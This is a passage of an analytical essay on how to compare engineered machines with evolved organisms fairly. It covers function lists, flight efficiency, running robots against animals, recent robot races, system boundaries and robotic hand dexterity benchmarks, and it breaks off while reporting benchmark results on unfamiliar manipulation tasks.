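Most inventions that seem to have no counterpart in nature have one when functions are described by their results. A heat engine turns fuel into motion, as muscle does. Vogel compares the two and says engines can be much more efficient and more powerful for their weight. Balloons stay up in the air, as birds do. Nuclear power gets usable energy from the surroundings, as plants do from sunlight. The Biomimicry Institute lists six forms of energy under converting energy, but nuclear energy is not among them. It includes nuclear radiation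 only as a threat that organisms protect themselves from. The list of functions should therefore include supplying energy but not nuclear fission.

Some functions remain one-sided after this and need a second rule. If both sides would benefit from an ability and only one has it, that counts as a loss for the other. Self-copying is an example. Engineers have wanted self-copying machines for decades, and Vincent describes how a colleague, Adrian Bowyer, tried to build a 3D printer that could make another of itself. Dropping self-copying from the list because no machine does it well would excuse engineers from a problem they have tried to solve.

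The same rule is harder to apply to evolution, which does not try to do anything. The equivalent test is whether organisms with the ability would leave more offspring. Traveling into orbit fails this test, since organisms would find no food there. Coevolving, which the Biomimicry Institute lists as a function, fails the test for engineers, because nobody wants a product to coevolve for its own sake. These cases belong on a separate list, with a count for each side, and should not be included in the win rate.

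Functions that only machines or only organisms perform can shift the win rate a long way unless researchers choose them before knowing who wins. Suppose machines lead in 40 of 100 shared functions. Adding 20 that only machines perform and 5 that only organisms perform raises the machines' win rate to 48%, and swapping those two numbers lowers it to 36%. A researcher could get either figure from the same 100 comparisons by thinking harder about one side's special abilities.

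### Overlapping functions and fine divisions

Several of AI Impacts' entries overlap. Hovering is a kind of flying, and an airliner could count as three wins for design, on flying, traveling far and traveling fast. But "liver function" is a single entry, although a liver makes bile, stores sugar, breaks down poisons and builds blood proteins. If engineers could match none of these, that would count as only one loss.

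The number of entries a list gives each area matters as much as which areas it covers. In AI Impacts' list, seven of the 32 entries, or 22%, are ways of moving around. The Biomimicry Institute's taxonomy has more than 160 functions, of which only three are for movement, one each for gases, liquids and solids, while fifteen are for sensing. A researcher who weighted every entry equally would give movement more than ten times as much weight with AI Impacts' list as with the taxonomy.

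Suppose machines lead in six of the seven movement functions and 10 of the other 25, which is half of the whole list. If movement instead counts as a single entry worth six-sevenths of a win, their share falls to 42%, even though the machines and animals are the same.

There is no single correct way to divide up functions, but a researcher can choose two divisions before starting, one coarse and one fine, and report the results for both. In the taxonomy, these could be the 30 sub-groups and the functions below them. If machines lead at one level and trail at the other, the result depends on how the functions were divided and is little evidence about how design compares with evolution.

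### Drawing ten functions

A random draw needs a rule that other people can repeat. One such rule is to take the digits of pi after the decimal point in pairs, keep every pair from 01 to 32, skip repeats and stop at ten. The pairs begin 14, 15, 92, 65, 35, 89, 79, 32, so the first three choices are numbers 14, 15 and 32 on AI Impacts' list. The 33rd pair gives the tenth. The table lists the ten functions in the order drawn, each with the closest sub-group in the Biomimicry Institute's taxonomy.

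| Place on the list | Function | Closest sub-group |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Pumping blood | Distribute resources |
| 15 | Breathing | Capture resources |
| 32 | Storing energy | Store resources |
| 26 | Adhesiveness | Attach |
| 28 | Moving a joint | Move |
| 19 | Producing light | Convert energy |
| 10 | Piercing | Physically break down |
| 20 | Detecting sound | Sense signals |
| 23 | Heat insulation | Protect from non-living threats |
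| 7 | Jumping | Move |

Unlike the usual examples, the sample has no aircraft or tall buildings, and piercing is the only function it shares with Yudkowsky's 2007 list and the MIRI page. Pumping blood and breathing overlap, since both help supply the body with oxygen. A researcher who had decided in advance to merge such pairs would take the next valid number, 06, and add traveling fast.

The ten functions cover nine of the taxonomy's 30 sub-groups. They don't include navigating, learning, computing or reproducing, and no other draw would have, because those functions aren't on the list. The sample is also small, so if machines led in five of the ten, they could plausibly lead in anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters of all 32 functions on the list.

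Another weakness of pi is that its digits are known in advance, so a researcher could quietly try several famous numbers and keep the sample with the most convenient results. Publishing the rule before scoring anything makes this harder, and using next week's lottery numbers makes it nearly impossible.

### Lists that favor nature

Biomimicry writers often choose examples in which evolution beats design. Benyus (1997), in *Biomimicry*, the book that made the term popular, writes that living things "have done everything we want to do". Her examples include termite mounds that stay at a steady 86°F, dragonflies that outmaneuver helicopters and hummingbirds that cross the Gulf of Mexico on less than a tenth of an ounce of fuel. These cases are striking, but she probably would not have included them if the organism had lost, and she leaves out tasks that organisms can't do, such as carrying 300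 passengers across the Gulf. Benyus and Yudkowsky both cite the rotating flagellum, he to show how rarely evolution has produced a wheel and she to show that the wheel is not uniquely human.

*Janine Benyus*, an article on the sustainability news site Trellis, goes further and says the Earth has created "the perfect answer" to every design challenge humans can imagine.

Spider silk shows how accurate figures can still mislead. Vogel quotes a review of Benyus's book in which silk is, ounce for ounce, five times as strong as steel and five times as impact-resistant as Kevlar. His table roughly supports both ratios. Silk and steel have the same tensile strength for the same thickness, and steel is about six times as dense. Silk also absorbs about five times as much energy as Kevlar before it breaks. But the reviewer reported the two measures on which silk wins. Steel is 20 times as stiff as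 silk, and silk gives back only 35% of the energy that stretches it. This low return is excellent for a web, which must not fling the fly back out, but bad for a spring.

Benyus's best-known argument is that life has been testing designs for 3.8 billion years, so "failures are fossils" and the species still around us show how to survive. McNally (2025), a radio host, opened an interview with her with a version of this line. But survival does not prove quality, because a species survives by leaving offspring and does not need to be the best at any particular task. Niklas and Walker point out that many organs balance conflicting demands and do not maximize performance at any one of them.

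Some record holders are extinct. The largest pterosaurs had wingspans of about ten meters, roughly three times that of a wandering albatross, and their extinction doesn't show that they flew badly. A fair comparison should use the best organism on record, living or extinct, and the best machine that ever worked, including retired ones such as Concorde.

The survivors that biologists have studied closely are themselves a selective sample. In *Overlooked sources of inspiration in biomimetic research*, Zhang, Baeckens and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search the titles, keywords and abstracts of 74,359 publications for the organisms that inspired them. Mammals make up 1.3% of known species but 44.1% of the cases in which researchers named a species. Humans account for 2,426 of those 7,164 cases. Without them, the mammals' share falls to about 15%, which is more than ten times their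 share of known species. More than half of all known species are insects, but researchers had drawn on only 157 insect species.

This bias can work against nature. Where researchers have tested only a few familiar animals, the best organism on record may be much worse than the best one alive, so a machine may beat the record but not some unstudied species. Less famous species do turn out to be useful. *Broadening the Taxonomic Breadth of Organisms in the Bio-Inspired Design Process* (2023) gives the example of steerable needles based on the egg-laying organ of parasitoid wasps. The score for each function should therefore include the number of species measured, because beating the best of three animals is much easier than beating the best of three thousand.

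## Choosing what to measure, and at what level

Once a function is on the list, someone still has to decide what counts as doing it well. Two accurate comparisons of flight favored different sides. Yudkowsky and Soares compared aircraft with birds on cargo weight and speed, and aircraft did better on both by large factors. AI Impacts compared flying machines with flying animals on energy use, and the animals did better.

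### Eleven flyers and two measures

AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares two animals and nine machines, which the group chose informally. It began with the Boeing 747-400, the wandering albatross and the monarch butterfly. It chose the two animals because they both fly long distances and have very different bodies.

When those three scored surprisingly close together on one measure, the group looked for machines built to save fuel. It added a paramotor (a paraglider whose pilot wears a propeller motor); the Gossamer Albatross, a human-powered aircraft that crossed the English Channel; and the Spirit of Butts' Farm, a model airplane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of gasoline. The group also added five more aircraft, from the Wright Flyer to the Airbus A320, "for reasons that are now obscure". It wanted to include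 tiny drones but found no data.

After seeing the first scores, the group looked for better machines but not for better animals. That would be a serious flaw if the machines had won. The animals won anyway, so a wider search among birds and insects could only have increased their lead.

The group used two measures. The first is the distance a flyer travels per unit of energy from its fuel or food, in meters per kilojoule (a kilojoule is about a quarter of a dietary calorie). The second multiplies this by the flyer's mass. The table lists seven of the eleven flyers, with low and high estimates where they differ.

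| Flyer | Mass × distance per unit of energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per unit of energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 240 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus A320 | 0.33–0.61 | 0.0078 |
| Gossamer Albatross | 0.19–0.46 | 2–4.6 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 100,000–600,000 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm | 0.086–0.16 | 32 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022–0.061 | 0.08–0.18 |

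A monarch butterfly flies at least 100 kilometers on one kilojoule, an albatross 240 meters and a 747 about two millimeters. The monarch flies 3,000 to 20,000 times as far as the best machine on this measure, the model airplane. When the measure also accounts for mass, the albatross beats the 747 by a factor of about 2 to 8, but the monarch does worse than four of the machines. *Flights of wonder*, a post announcing the end of the study, concludes that "Evolution mostly won."

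| Measure | Leader | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of cargo | Aircraft | 10,000 |
| Speed | Aircraft | More than 10 |
| Mass × distance per unit of energy | Albatross | 2–8 |
| Distance per unit of energy | Monarch butterfly | 3,000–20,000 |

The two enormous factors mostly reflect size. A flyer has to hold up its own weight, and the resulting drag grows roughly in proportion to that weight, so heavier flyers get less far on a kilojoule. Being small helps with distance per kilojoule, just as being large helps with cargo. Multiplying distance per kilojoule by mass removes most of this effect and leaves two qualities of the design, which are how much lift the wings give for their drag and how much of the fuel's energy becomes thrust. On that measure all eleven flyers fall within a factor of 100, while on distance per kilojoule they spread over more than eight orders of magnitude.

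Whether aviation has progressed depends on the measure. From the Wright Flyer to the 747-400, the middle estimate for mass times distance per unit of energy rose about 14-fold, but distance per unit of energy fell to about a sixtieth of the Wright Flyer's because airliners became much heavier.

AI Impacts calls its results weak evidence about what engineers or natural selection could achieve. The sample is small, and neither process optimized for these two measures alone. An albatross also has to catch fish and raise chicks, and the paramotor's pilot was trying to set a record that required a paramotor. AI Impacts thinks that either process might do far better if it optimized directly for the measures, but it also takes the narrow spread on mass times distance as some evidence that large improvements would be hard to find.

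Neither measure quite captures how well a flyer carries a load, because both leave out the load or count the flyer's own body as part of it. If cargo makes up a quarter of a loaded 747's weight, and an albatross flying home to its chick carries food equal to a tenth of its total weight, then on the middle estimates the 747 moves 0.15 kilograms of cargo one meter per joule, and the albatross 0.22. The albatross's advantage shrinks from a factor of 3.6 to 1.4, which is well within the uncertainty, and it disappears if the food is less than 7% of the bird's total weight.

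The albatross also gains energy from the wind by soaring, and monarchs ride air currents too. AI Impacts allowed this and counted only the energy the animals burned. But it admitted only flyers that are heavier than air and power themselves, which excludes gliders. Pilots have flown gliders more than 2,000 kilometers without burning fuel after launch, so admitting gliders would have given engineers an almost unbeatable score on both measures.

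### Better parts and worse runners

Whether design or evolution wins depends on the measure in flight, and in running it depends on the level, whole runners or their parts. Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024) compared legged robots with running animals at both levels in *Why animals can outrun robots*.

In the comparison of whole runners, animals led on range, agility and robustness. Range is how far a runner gets on its own in a given environment. Agility covers speed, jumping and turning. Robustness is how well a runner keeps its range and agility when its body or the ground changes.

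Range came closest to an exception. Ranger, a robot built to set distance records, once walked 65 kilometers in 31 hours on a single battery charge. Engineers and biologists usually express the energy used in walking or running as

Cost of transport = energy used / (weight × distance)

which is a plain number, and lower is better. It is AI Impacts' measure turned upside down, with weight in place of mass, and on that scale the 747 scores about 0.17 and the albatross about 0.05. Ranger's cost of transport was half that of a walking person. But it walked on a smooth track, where a small rock could have made it fall, and athletes who eat on the way can run hundreds of kilometers over several days on rough ground.

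The gap between animals and robots was wider for robustness. A horse's weight increases 20-fold as it grows, a rhinoceros beetle can carry 30 times its own weight without tiring, and many lizards and insects shed a limb to escape a predator and keep moving. Robots lose most of their range and agility when they carry a heavy load or damage a leg.

Burden and colleagues then divided runners into five subsystems: power, frame, actuation (the muscles or motors), sensing and control. *Supplementary Materials for Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, 2024) summarizes the comparison in 16 measures. The table shows whether animals or robots lead on each.

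| Subsystem | Machines lead | Organisms lead | Roughly level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Delivered power, refueling speed | Stored energy | |
| Frame | Stiffness, strength, energy stored when bent | | |
| Actuation | Power | | Peak torque (turning force) |
| Sensing | Sensitivity to strain | Number of strain sensors | Sensitivity to light, number of light sensors |
| Control | Signal delay, bandwidth | Number of neurons, number of synapses | |
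| **Total** | **9** | **4** | **3** |

Motors have slightly higher torque per kilogram than muscle, but their range (14 to 164 newton-meters per kilogram) largely overlaps muscle's (6 to 133). Counting this difference as a win gives machines ten wins.

Machines lead by a wide margin on several measures. Carbon fiber is about six times as strong as bone of the same weight. Motors deliver 1,000 to 10,000 watts per kilogram, compared with 50 to 350 for muscle. Relative to the time a leg takes to swing, signals in a network cable arrive about 900 times faster than signals in a nerve. Among the measures that affect range, organisms lead most in energy storage, where a kilogram of body fat supplies 6.7 kilowatt-hours, compared with 0.2 for a kilogram of robot battery.

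The other three measures on which organisms lead are counts of strain sensors, neurons and synapses, which do not show how well those parts work. Burden and colleagues point out that some parasitic wasps fly, feed and find hosts with fewer than 400 neurons. Without the four measures that only count components, machines lead on nine, organisms lead on one, and they tie on two.

The table also favors machines, because it compares each organ with whichever technology does best on that measure. In the power subsystem, batteries beat metabolism on delivered power and gasoline beats it on refueling, but a robot that runs on one of them does not get the other's advantage. A battery stores about a thirtieth as much energy as the same weight of fat. BigDog, Burden's gasoline-powered example, delivers about a seventh as much power per kilogram of engine as an animal does per kilogram of mitochondria,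 the parts of cells that release energy from food. Metabolism beats a gasoline engine on two of the three power measures.

(The figure for how fast digestion refuels a person, 0.8 kilowatts per kilogram of gut, also appears to be ten times too high. The supplement's own inputs give about 440 watts for a gut of 5.7 kilograms, or 0.08. Gasoline wins on refueling either way.)

Burden and colleagues avoided a worse form of this problem by leaving out technologies that no runner uses to run, such as spider silk and nuclear reactors. A stricter rule would compare an animal's set of parts only with the set in a single working robot.

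### Why good parts do not add up

Since the parts explain so little of the gap, Burden and colleagues conclude that animals run better because their parts work together better. They call this integration, and they identify four obstacles to achieving it in robots.

Engineers lack good measures of agility and robustness, so they cannot steadily improve either. Parts also constrain each other. For example, a gearbox lets a light motor match a muscle's torque, but it adds weight and wastes energy. Combining parts can also produce behavior, good or bad, that none of them has alone, and engineers often discover this only by building the combination. There are also far too many possible combinations to search one by one.

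Burden and colleagues support the conclusion by imagining a running robot that burns fat and has a carbon-fiber frame, real muscles, sensors throughout its body, fast cables and an enormous artificial nervous system. They suspect that even in a simulation with unbreakable frames, ideal motors and almost unlimited computing power, such a robot would not approach an animal's agility or robustness.

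Burden and colleagues did not run the simulation, so this is an informed guess. The rest of the argument proceeds by elimination, so it depends on how complete the list of measures is. They mention several advantages of organisms that their measures miss: bone resists the spread of cracks, and muscle comes in many shapes to fit different parts of the body. If such properties matter a great deal, some of what looks like better integration could come from better parts.

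Famous examples such as steel against flesh and transistors against neurons compare parts. For running, counting parts gives nine wins for machines and four for organisms, while counting whole runners in 2024 gives three wins for organisms. A list that compares parts for some functions and whole systems for others can give almost any total.

### The robots of 2025 and 2026

Running robots have improved quickly since Burden and colleagues wrote. In April 2025, 21 humanoid robots entered a half marathon in Beijing and six finished, according to *Walking Before They Run*, an infographic from the engineering society ASME. The fastest, Tiangong Ultra, took two hours and 40 minutes, with three battery changes and one fall. In April 2026, a robot called Lightning, built by the phone company Honor, won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human record of 57 minutes and 20 seconds, according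 to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026).

Sprinting followed in August 2026, when a redesigned Tiangong Ultra ran 100 meters in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. AsiaOne's *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026) compares the two runs. Tiangong started upright, and the sports scientist Iain Hunter estimates that Bolt would have reached the five-meter mark almost two seconds earlier. The robot then caught up by taking shorter, much faster steps, and it did not tire near the end as human sprinters do. Bolt would therefore win a five-meter race even though the robot is faster over 100 meters.

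Usain Bolt is the wrong benchmark for comparing design with evolution, because people are mediocre sprinters. A cheetah at the Cincinnati Zoo ran 100 meters in 5.95 seconds in 2012. Burden and colleagues wrote that animals of every size were faster than robots. People are no longer faster than robots, but the fastest animals still are.

The most informative result for range is a marathon that RAIBO2, a four-legged robot from the South Korean university KAIST, finished on a single battery charge in four hours, 19 minutes and 52 seconds. The run took place on November 17, 2024, according to KAIST, and *Nature* published the study in September 2026. *Korean quadruped robot's marathon triumph featured in Nature* (Jhoo, 2026) reports that RAIBO2 used about 1,280 watt-hours and could have gone about 65 kilometers on a full battery. Its cost of transport was 0.25, compared with 0.37 for a human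 runner, according to *四足机器人跑完马拉松* (赵, 2026). No four-legged robot had beaten the human figure before.

RAIBO2's projected range of 65 kilometers only equals the distance Ranger had already walked, but RAIBO2 runs more than four times as fast and climbed 286 meters on the way. It uses less energy per meter than a person but does not have a longer range, because fat holds so much energy. At a cost of transport of 0.37, a 70-kilogram runner uses about 250 joules per meter. By the supplement's figures, a kilogram of fat tissue contains about 34 million joules, enough for about 135 kilometers. Nobody can run at marathon pace on fat alone, so this is an upper limit, but it is twice the robot's range, and the fat weighs a small fraction of what the battery does.

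RAIBO2 also offers a partial test of the claim about integration. In *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human*, Krywko reports that the KAIST team found about two thirds of the robot's energy losses became heat in the motors and their electronics. The team lightened the legs and used the saved weight for a larger battery. It chose motors that need less current for the same torque, and trained the robot in simulation to put its feet down softly without slipping. These changes gave RAIBO2 roughly three times the range of other four-legged robots. Much of this is integration of the kind Burden and colleagues recommended, although the team also improved some parts.

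Experts attribute the half-marathon times to similar work. In Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026), the computer scientist Alan Fern credits "good old-fashioned engineering and investment". The roboticist Yanran Ding says in the same article that cooling had been the bottleneck for long runs. Honor solved this problem with a liquid cooling system adapted from its phones.

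Robustness has changed the least. Tiangong Ultra ended its first record run by crashing into a padded wall. Lightning hit a barricade, fell and waited for its handlers to stand it up. Jack Guo, who leads Tiangong Ultra's development, now wants to make it more reliable, according to Reuters' *After outrunning Usain Bolt, China's robot champion races towards real-world work* (2026). RAIBO2 had a camera but no software to interpret the road, so a person steered it.

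The roboticist Rodney Brooks calls the Beijing race a publicity stunt. He argues that a person who runs a half marathon must also have good balance, perception and resilience, so we can infer much more than speed from their time. We can't infer the same from a robot's time, because its builders can develop speed without the other abilities. A race time may be a reasonable stand-in for general ability when comparing two people, but it is a poor one when comparing a person with a machine, which is a good reason to measure the other abilities directly.

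### What counts as part of the machine

Lightning's win depended on a rule that penalized remote control. A second Lightning robot, steered remotely, finished in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, about two minutes ahead of the winner. The organizers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, according to Mastercard's *Robots redefining movement* (2026). This raised the second robot's time to 57:59, slower than both the winner and the human record.

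Any comparison needs a system boundary, which is a decision about what belongs to the competitor and what belongs to its surroundings. The operator and fresh batteries could each be placed on either side. The engineer Katie Byl told Krywko that the humanoid robots in China needed several battery swaps from a support team that jogged alongside. A robot that depends on such swaps can run only as far as its support team can follow.

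Energy is harder to compare because the boundary can go in several places. RAIBO2's cost of transport of 0.25 counts electricity from its battery. The human figure of 0.37 counts the chemical energy in food, because physiologists usually calculate it from the oxygen a runner uses. To treat both sides alike, one could count the chemical energy in the power station's fuel. RAIBO2 would then be more efficient only if at least 68% of that energy reached its battery (0.25 divided by 0.37). Even the best gas-fired power stations turn only slightly more than 60% into electricity, so the runner is more efficient at that boundary.

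Measuring from sunlight reverses the result again, and the robot wins easily. A solar panel turns about a fifth of the sunlight that falls on it into electricity, while most crops store around 1% or less as chemical energy. Any of the three boundaries is acceptable, but a comparison that counts battery power on one side and food on the other uses two different ones.

Roads matter as much as energy in this comparison. Running is a method, and the function it serves is crossing land. Burden and colleagues studied only legged movement, to keep the work manageable and because decades of research have produced many legged robots to compare with animals. For people crossing land, the best machine is usually a car, which easily beats a cheetah on a road. But someone had to build the road, and animals readily cross mud, snow, rubble and crevices without one. The comparison should therefore report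 two results, one with a prepared surface and one without. Satellite navigation raises the same question on a larger scale, because the device depends on a network of satellites.

Repair and manufacture are easy to overlook because animals do both internally. Burden and colleagues point out that an animal has to grow from a single cell, mend itself and carry everything it needs to reproduce, while workshops and factories build and repair robots. An albatross's bones and muscles therefore include equipment for growth and repair that, for a 747, stays on the ground. A fair comparison that counts the energy used to build and maintain the aircraft should also count the energy the albatross's parents used over months of catching food for it as a chick.

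Researchers should draw the measurement boundary at the same stage for design and evolution, and state where it is. If moving it changes the winner, they should report the result for each boundary.

### The score sheet

The cases in the following sections all use the same score sheet. The researcher fills in the function, the measures and the system boundary before looking up any performance figures, and chooses at least one measure each for amount, speed, resources used and reliability. This prevents the researcher from switching from energy to cargo weight, or the reverse, after seeing the figures. Whole systems go on the main sheet. Parts may have a separate sheet, which is used to explain a result but is not counted in the tally.

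Design or evolution leads on a measure only if its lead is larger than the uncertainty in the estimates. The albatross leads the 747 because even its lowest estimate beats the 747's highest, while motors and muscle count as tied on torque. The comparison keeps every measure, including those without data. It has no overall score, because Burden and colleagues found no principled way to average such different measures.

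The example below fills in the sheet for flight. Its measures come from writers who already knew some of the results, so it illustrates the form but is not a fair test.

| Entry | What goes in it | Example: flight |
|---|---|---|
| Function | A task, stated without a method | Traveling through the air, with or without a load |
| Measures | Chosen before looking up results | Cargo weight, speed, mass × distance per unit of energy, distance per unit of energy, safety in gusts |
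| Boundary | What each side may use without counting it | Fuel and food count; wind, airports, factories and breeding do not |
| Best organism | The best on record, living or extinct, and the number of species measured | For energy, the albatross and the monarch, out of two species |
| Best machine | The best that ever worked | For energy, the 747-400 and the Spirit of Butts' Farm, out of nine |
| Leader on each measure | Who leads and by what factor, "level" or "no data" | Machines on cargo (10,000) and speed (more than 10); organisms on mass × distance (2–8) and distance (3,000–20,000); no data on gusts |
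| How the gap is moving | Past and present results on the same measure | On mass × distance, aircraft improved about 14-fold from the Wright Flyer to the 747-400 |

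## Adding the missing cases: handling objects

The usual comparisons of design with evolution leave out handling objects, as does AI Impacts' list of 32 functions, although the list includes lifting heavy things and moving a joint. Yet cooking, nursing and most repair work consist largely of picking things up, using them and putting them down. Roboticists call skilled handling of objects "dexterous manipulation".

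Handling objects qualifies under AI Impacts' own rule, because organisms and engineers would both gain from doing it better, and engineers have worked on it for 65 years. Adding it because machines do it badly would be selecting on the outcome. It is still a hand-picked case, so the result cannot show how often organisms outperform machines at other functions.

The function is to pick up, use and put down objects, and having five fingers is only one method. In *DexSuite* (2026), robots completed five of the 11 tasks as well with a simple two-jaw gripper as with a jointed hand. The measures are weight lifted, precision, time per task, energy per task, success on practiced tasks, success on unfamiliar tasks, and the number of grasps before something breaks. Because a prepared workplace helps a robot as a road helps a car, each measure needs one result for places where someone has arranged the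 objects in advance, such as a production line, and another for places like a kitchen.

### What a human hand does

According to the encyclopedia article *Humanoid hand*, the human hand has about 27 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving. More than thirty muscles drive them. About half of these muscles are in the forearm and pull on the hand through tendons, which keeps the fingers thin. Adults can typically squeeze with a force equal to the weight of 30 to 50 kilograms.

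Handling objects depends as much on the skin as on the muscles. Rodney Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) collects research on touch. The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to steady pressure and others to changes, including the faint vibrations of an object that is starting to slip. Other sensors measure how far each muscle has stretched and how hard it is pulling.

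These sensors let people hold things gently. In lifting experiments in the 1980s, the Swedish physiologists Roland Johansson and Göran Westling found that people grip an object only a little harder than they must to keep it from slipping. If it slips, the fingers tighten about 70 milliseconds later, before the person has decided to do anything. People take about 200 milliseconds to react to something they see. A glass in free fall drops about 2 centimeters in 70 milliseconds and 20 centimeters in 200.

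Brooks describes two films from Johansson's lab that show the effect of losing touch. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fails several times to pick up a match and fumbles to turn it the right way round. She still lights it, but takes four times as long.

### Why robot hands are hard to build

A motor in each joint makes a hand easy to control, but 16 to 20 small motors are expensive, get hot and limit the force of each finger. Motors in the forearm can pull tendons, as muscles do, but the tendons rub, stretch and go slack. Rigid rods are strong and cheap, but most hands that use them have only about six independent movements. Pei (2026) describes these options in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* and notes that many new hands combine them.

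*How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control* (Lee, 2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum interview in which Alberto Rodriguez of the robot maker Boston Dynamics says, "Hands are a ruthless design trade-off." Rodriguez thinks many current designs give up reliability and ease of manufacture.

His company instead gave its humanoid robot Atlas a new hand with four fingers and 13 degrees of freedom. Before dropping the little finger, staff taped their own to the ring finger for a day to see what they could no longer do, Фокин (2026) reports in *Робот Atlas остался без мизинца*. They decided that a fifth finger was not worth three more motors. The hand can hold a drill and press its trigger at the same time. It can also carry more than 45 kilograms, according to Europa Press' *Boston Dynamics muestra la nueva mano de su robot humanoide Atlas* (2026).

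Other engineers would have added motors. The electronics company Xiaomi studied 1,827 factory procedures and found that hands with 17 to 21 degrees of freedom achieved 15–38% higher rates of stable grasping than hands with 6 to 15. Pei, who reports the study, notes that Xiaomi makes such hands.

Touch sensors have to survive on the surface of a hand that bangs into things. One research hand that Pei covers has 283 of them, about a sixtieth of the number in a human hand. Counting parts reveals little about how well they work, as the comparison of running robots with animals showed, but the number of touch sensors matters because each one can detect a slip only at its own location.

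Durability is another weakness. A worker who grasps something every ten seconds of an eight-hour shift does so about 2,900 times a day and 700,000 times a year. The maker of the Wuji Hand claims more than 300,000 grasps, or about five months of such work. An open-source hand called ORCA ran 10,000 cycles without failing, so it can last at least three or four days.

Training is difficult too. A person can steer a robot hand to give it examples to copy, but controlling 20 joints is slow, and the person usually can't feel the forces. Simulated practice takes less human effort, but a simulator has to calculate friction and pressure wherever two surfaces meet, and small errors can change whether an object slips. Фокин reports on a four-legged robot with an arm that learned in simulation to drag furniture. It moved simulated chairs to the right place 94% of the time, but succeeded with real furniture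 in only 40 of 58 attempts, or 69%.

### Brooks against learning from video

Several companies hope to avoid the shortage of examples by training robots on video of people at work. Tesla and Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, were both planning to do this when Brooks argued that it would fail.

Brooks argues that engineers put the data into a form suited to the task in each of machine learning's great successes, such as turning speech into text, labelling images and writing prose. This is easy to miss because the systems seem to have learned everything from raw data. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands using methods that telephone engineers had developed to keep voices intelligible. Nobody has comparable technology for recording, sending and replaying touch. Video captures how hands move but not what they feel, so Brooks thinks it leaves out the data that matter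 most. He also suspects that people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, whereas robots usually learn to go directly from what they sense to what they do next.

Brooks concludes that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He has a commercial interest in the question because his company sells wheeled warehouse robots, but the companies he criticizes have a commercial interest too.

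Figure argues that humanoids can learn directly from everyday video because they see the world from the same height as people and move in similar ways. Some evidence supports this. Pei cites a project called EgoScale, in which a model's errors in predicting movements fell steadily as it trained on more hours of human activity, and robots that used it completed more tasks. But the benefit depends on the kind of recording. In another project, Liber-0, 10,000 hours of data from people wearing gloves were more useful than 200 times as many hours of web video.

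This result supports Brooks on the value of ordinary video but does not prove him right about touch. Gloves also record the position of each finger more accurately than a camera does, and that alone could explain the advantage. Boston Dynamics avoids part of his objection, because it covered the fingertips and palm of Atlas's hand with touch sensors and has started transferring skills to it from simulated practice, in which a robot learns by trial and error. Whether such practice can replace the recordings of touch that Brooks wants depends largely on how well engineers can simulate contact.

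### Sixty-six tasks in simulation

The most detailed recent test, *HandsOn* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026), was led from Tsinghua University in Beijing and sets 66 tasks for a simulated pair of robot arms with 20-jointed hands. People wearing gloves steered the simulated hands and recorded 18,000 successful examples, about 56 hours in all, covering 50 of the tasks. The other 16 have no examples, so they test whether a robot can do something new.

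Luo and colleagues trained eight policies, programs that turn camera images and an instruction into movements, on all 50 tasks. Each policy had 100 attempts per task, with a time limit three times as long as most of the human examples took. The best policy, OpenWAM, succeeded 29.1% of the time. The table groups the tasks by required skill and gives the average for all eight policies.

| Skill | Tasks | Example | Success |
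|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing or flicking without a grasp | 2 | Spinning a propeller | 51% |
| Moving a hinge, drawer or lid | 6 | Opening a laptop | 43% |
| Picking up, carrying and releasing | 13 | Putting a cup on a plate | 35% |
| Working a button, trigger or knob | 9 | Pressing a soap pump | 14% |
| Pouring or filling | 3 | Pouring seasonings | 13% |
| Turning an object in or between the hands | 5 | Setting a cup upright | 11% |
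| Using a tool on another object | 6 | Hammering a nail | 3% |
| Fitting things together precisely | 6 | Inserting a peg | 2% |

Grasping is no longer the main problem. In one task the robot had to move a computer mouse onto its pad and then click it, but in 443 of 800 attempts the fingers pressed a button too early, often while closing around the mouse. In another task it had to turn two knobs to target positions and hold both there. Each hand reached its target in about half of the attempts, but both knobs were in position at the same moment in only 38 of 800, and only five attempts succeeded. The hands usually turned a knob past its target.

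Slow reactions may contribute. The policies plan 16 or 30 steps at a time, each lasting a thirtieth of a second, so they respond to new images only every half second to a second. When one hand passed a block to the other and let go too soon, the block typically fell within 0.3 seconds. A person's fingers would have tightened much sooner. Luo and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the lowest-scoring policy, at 12.4%, was one of those that responded to new images more often. Some developers now add a fast control layer beneath the policy to respond to contact.

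The human operators completed all 66 tasks using the same simulated hands, so most of the gap on this test must come from control, not the hardware. The operators guided the hands by watching the scene, which suggests that people can do these tasks without much touch, just as the woman with numb fingertips could eventually light a match. This weakens the strongest reading of Brooks's argument. But the operators could draw on a lifetime of touch, which a robot trained on video lacks.

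The 29% is not an estimate of how much everyday handling robots can do. Researchers who build a benchmark have little reason to include tasks that every robot can already do, which biases the selection against machines. In the other direction, HandsOn includes only tasks that a person can do through a robot hand, so it leaves out anything that needs a human hand. It also keeps only successful human examples, so the operators' failure rate is unknown. Since the attempts took place in a simulator, real robots might do worse.

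### Unfamiliar tasks and the laundry

Every trained policy succeeded less than 1% of the time on the 16 tasks without examples. These tasks include folding a towel, squeezing a sponge and opening a trash bin, as well as combinations of skills the policies had practiced separately. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6, which had no training on any of the 66 tasks, succeeded in 3 of 160 attempts (1.9%) on the 16 new tasks, each time at opening the trash bin or standing a bottle upright. It succeeded in 5.2% of attempts on the other 50 tasks.

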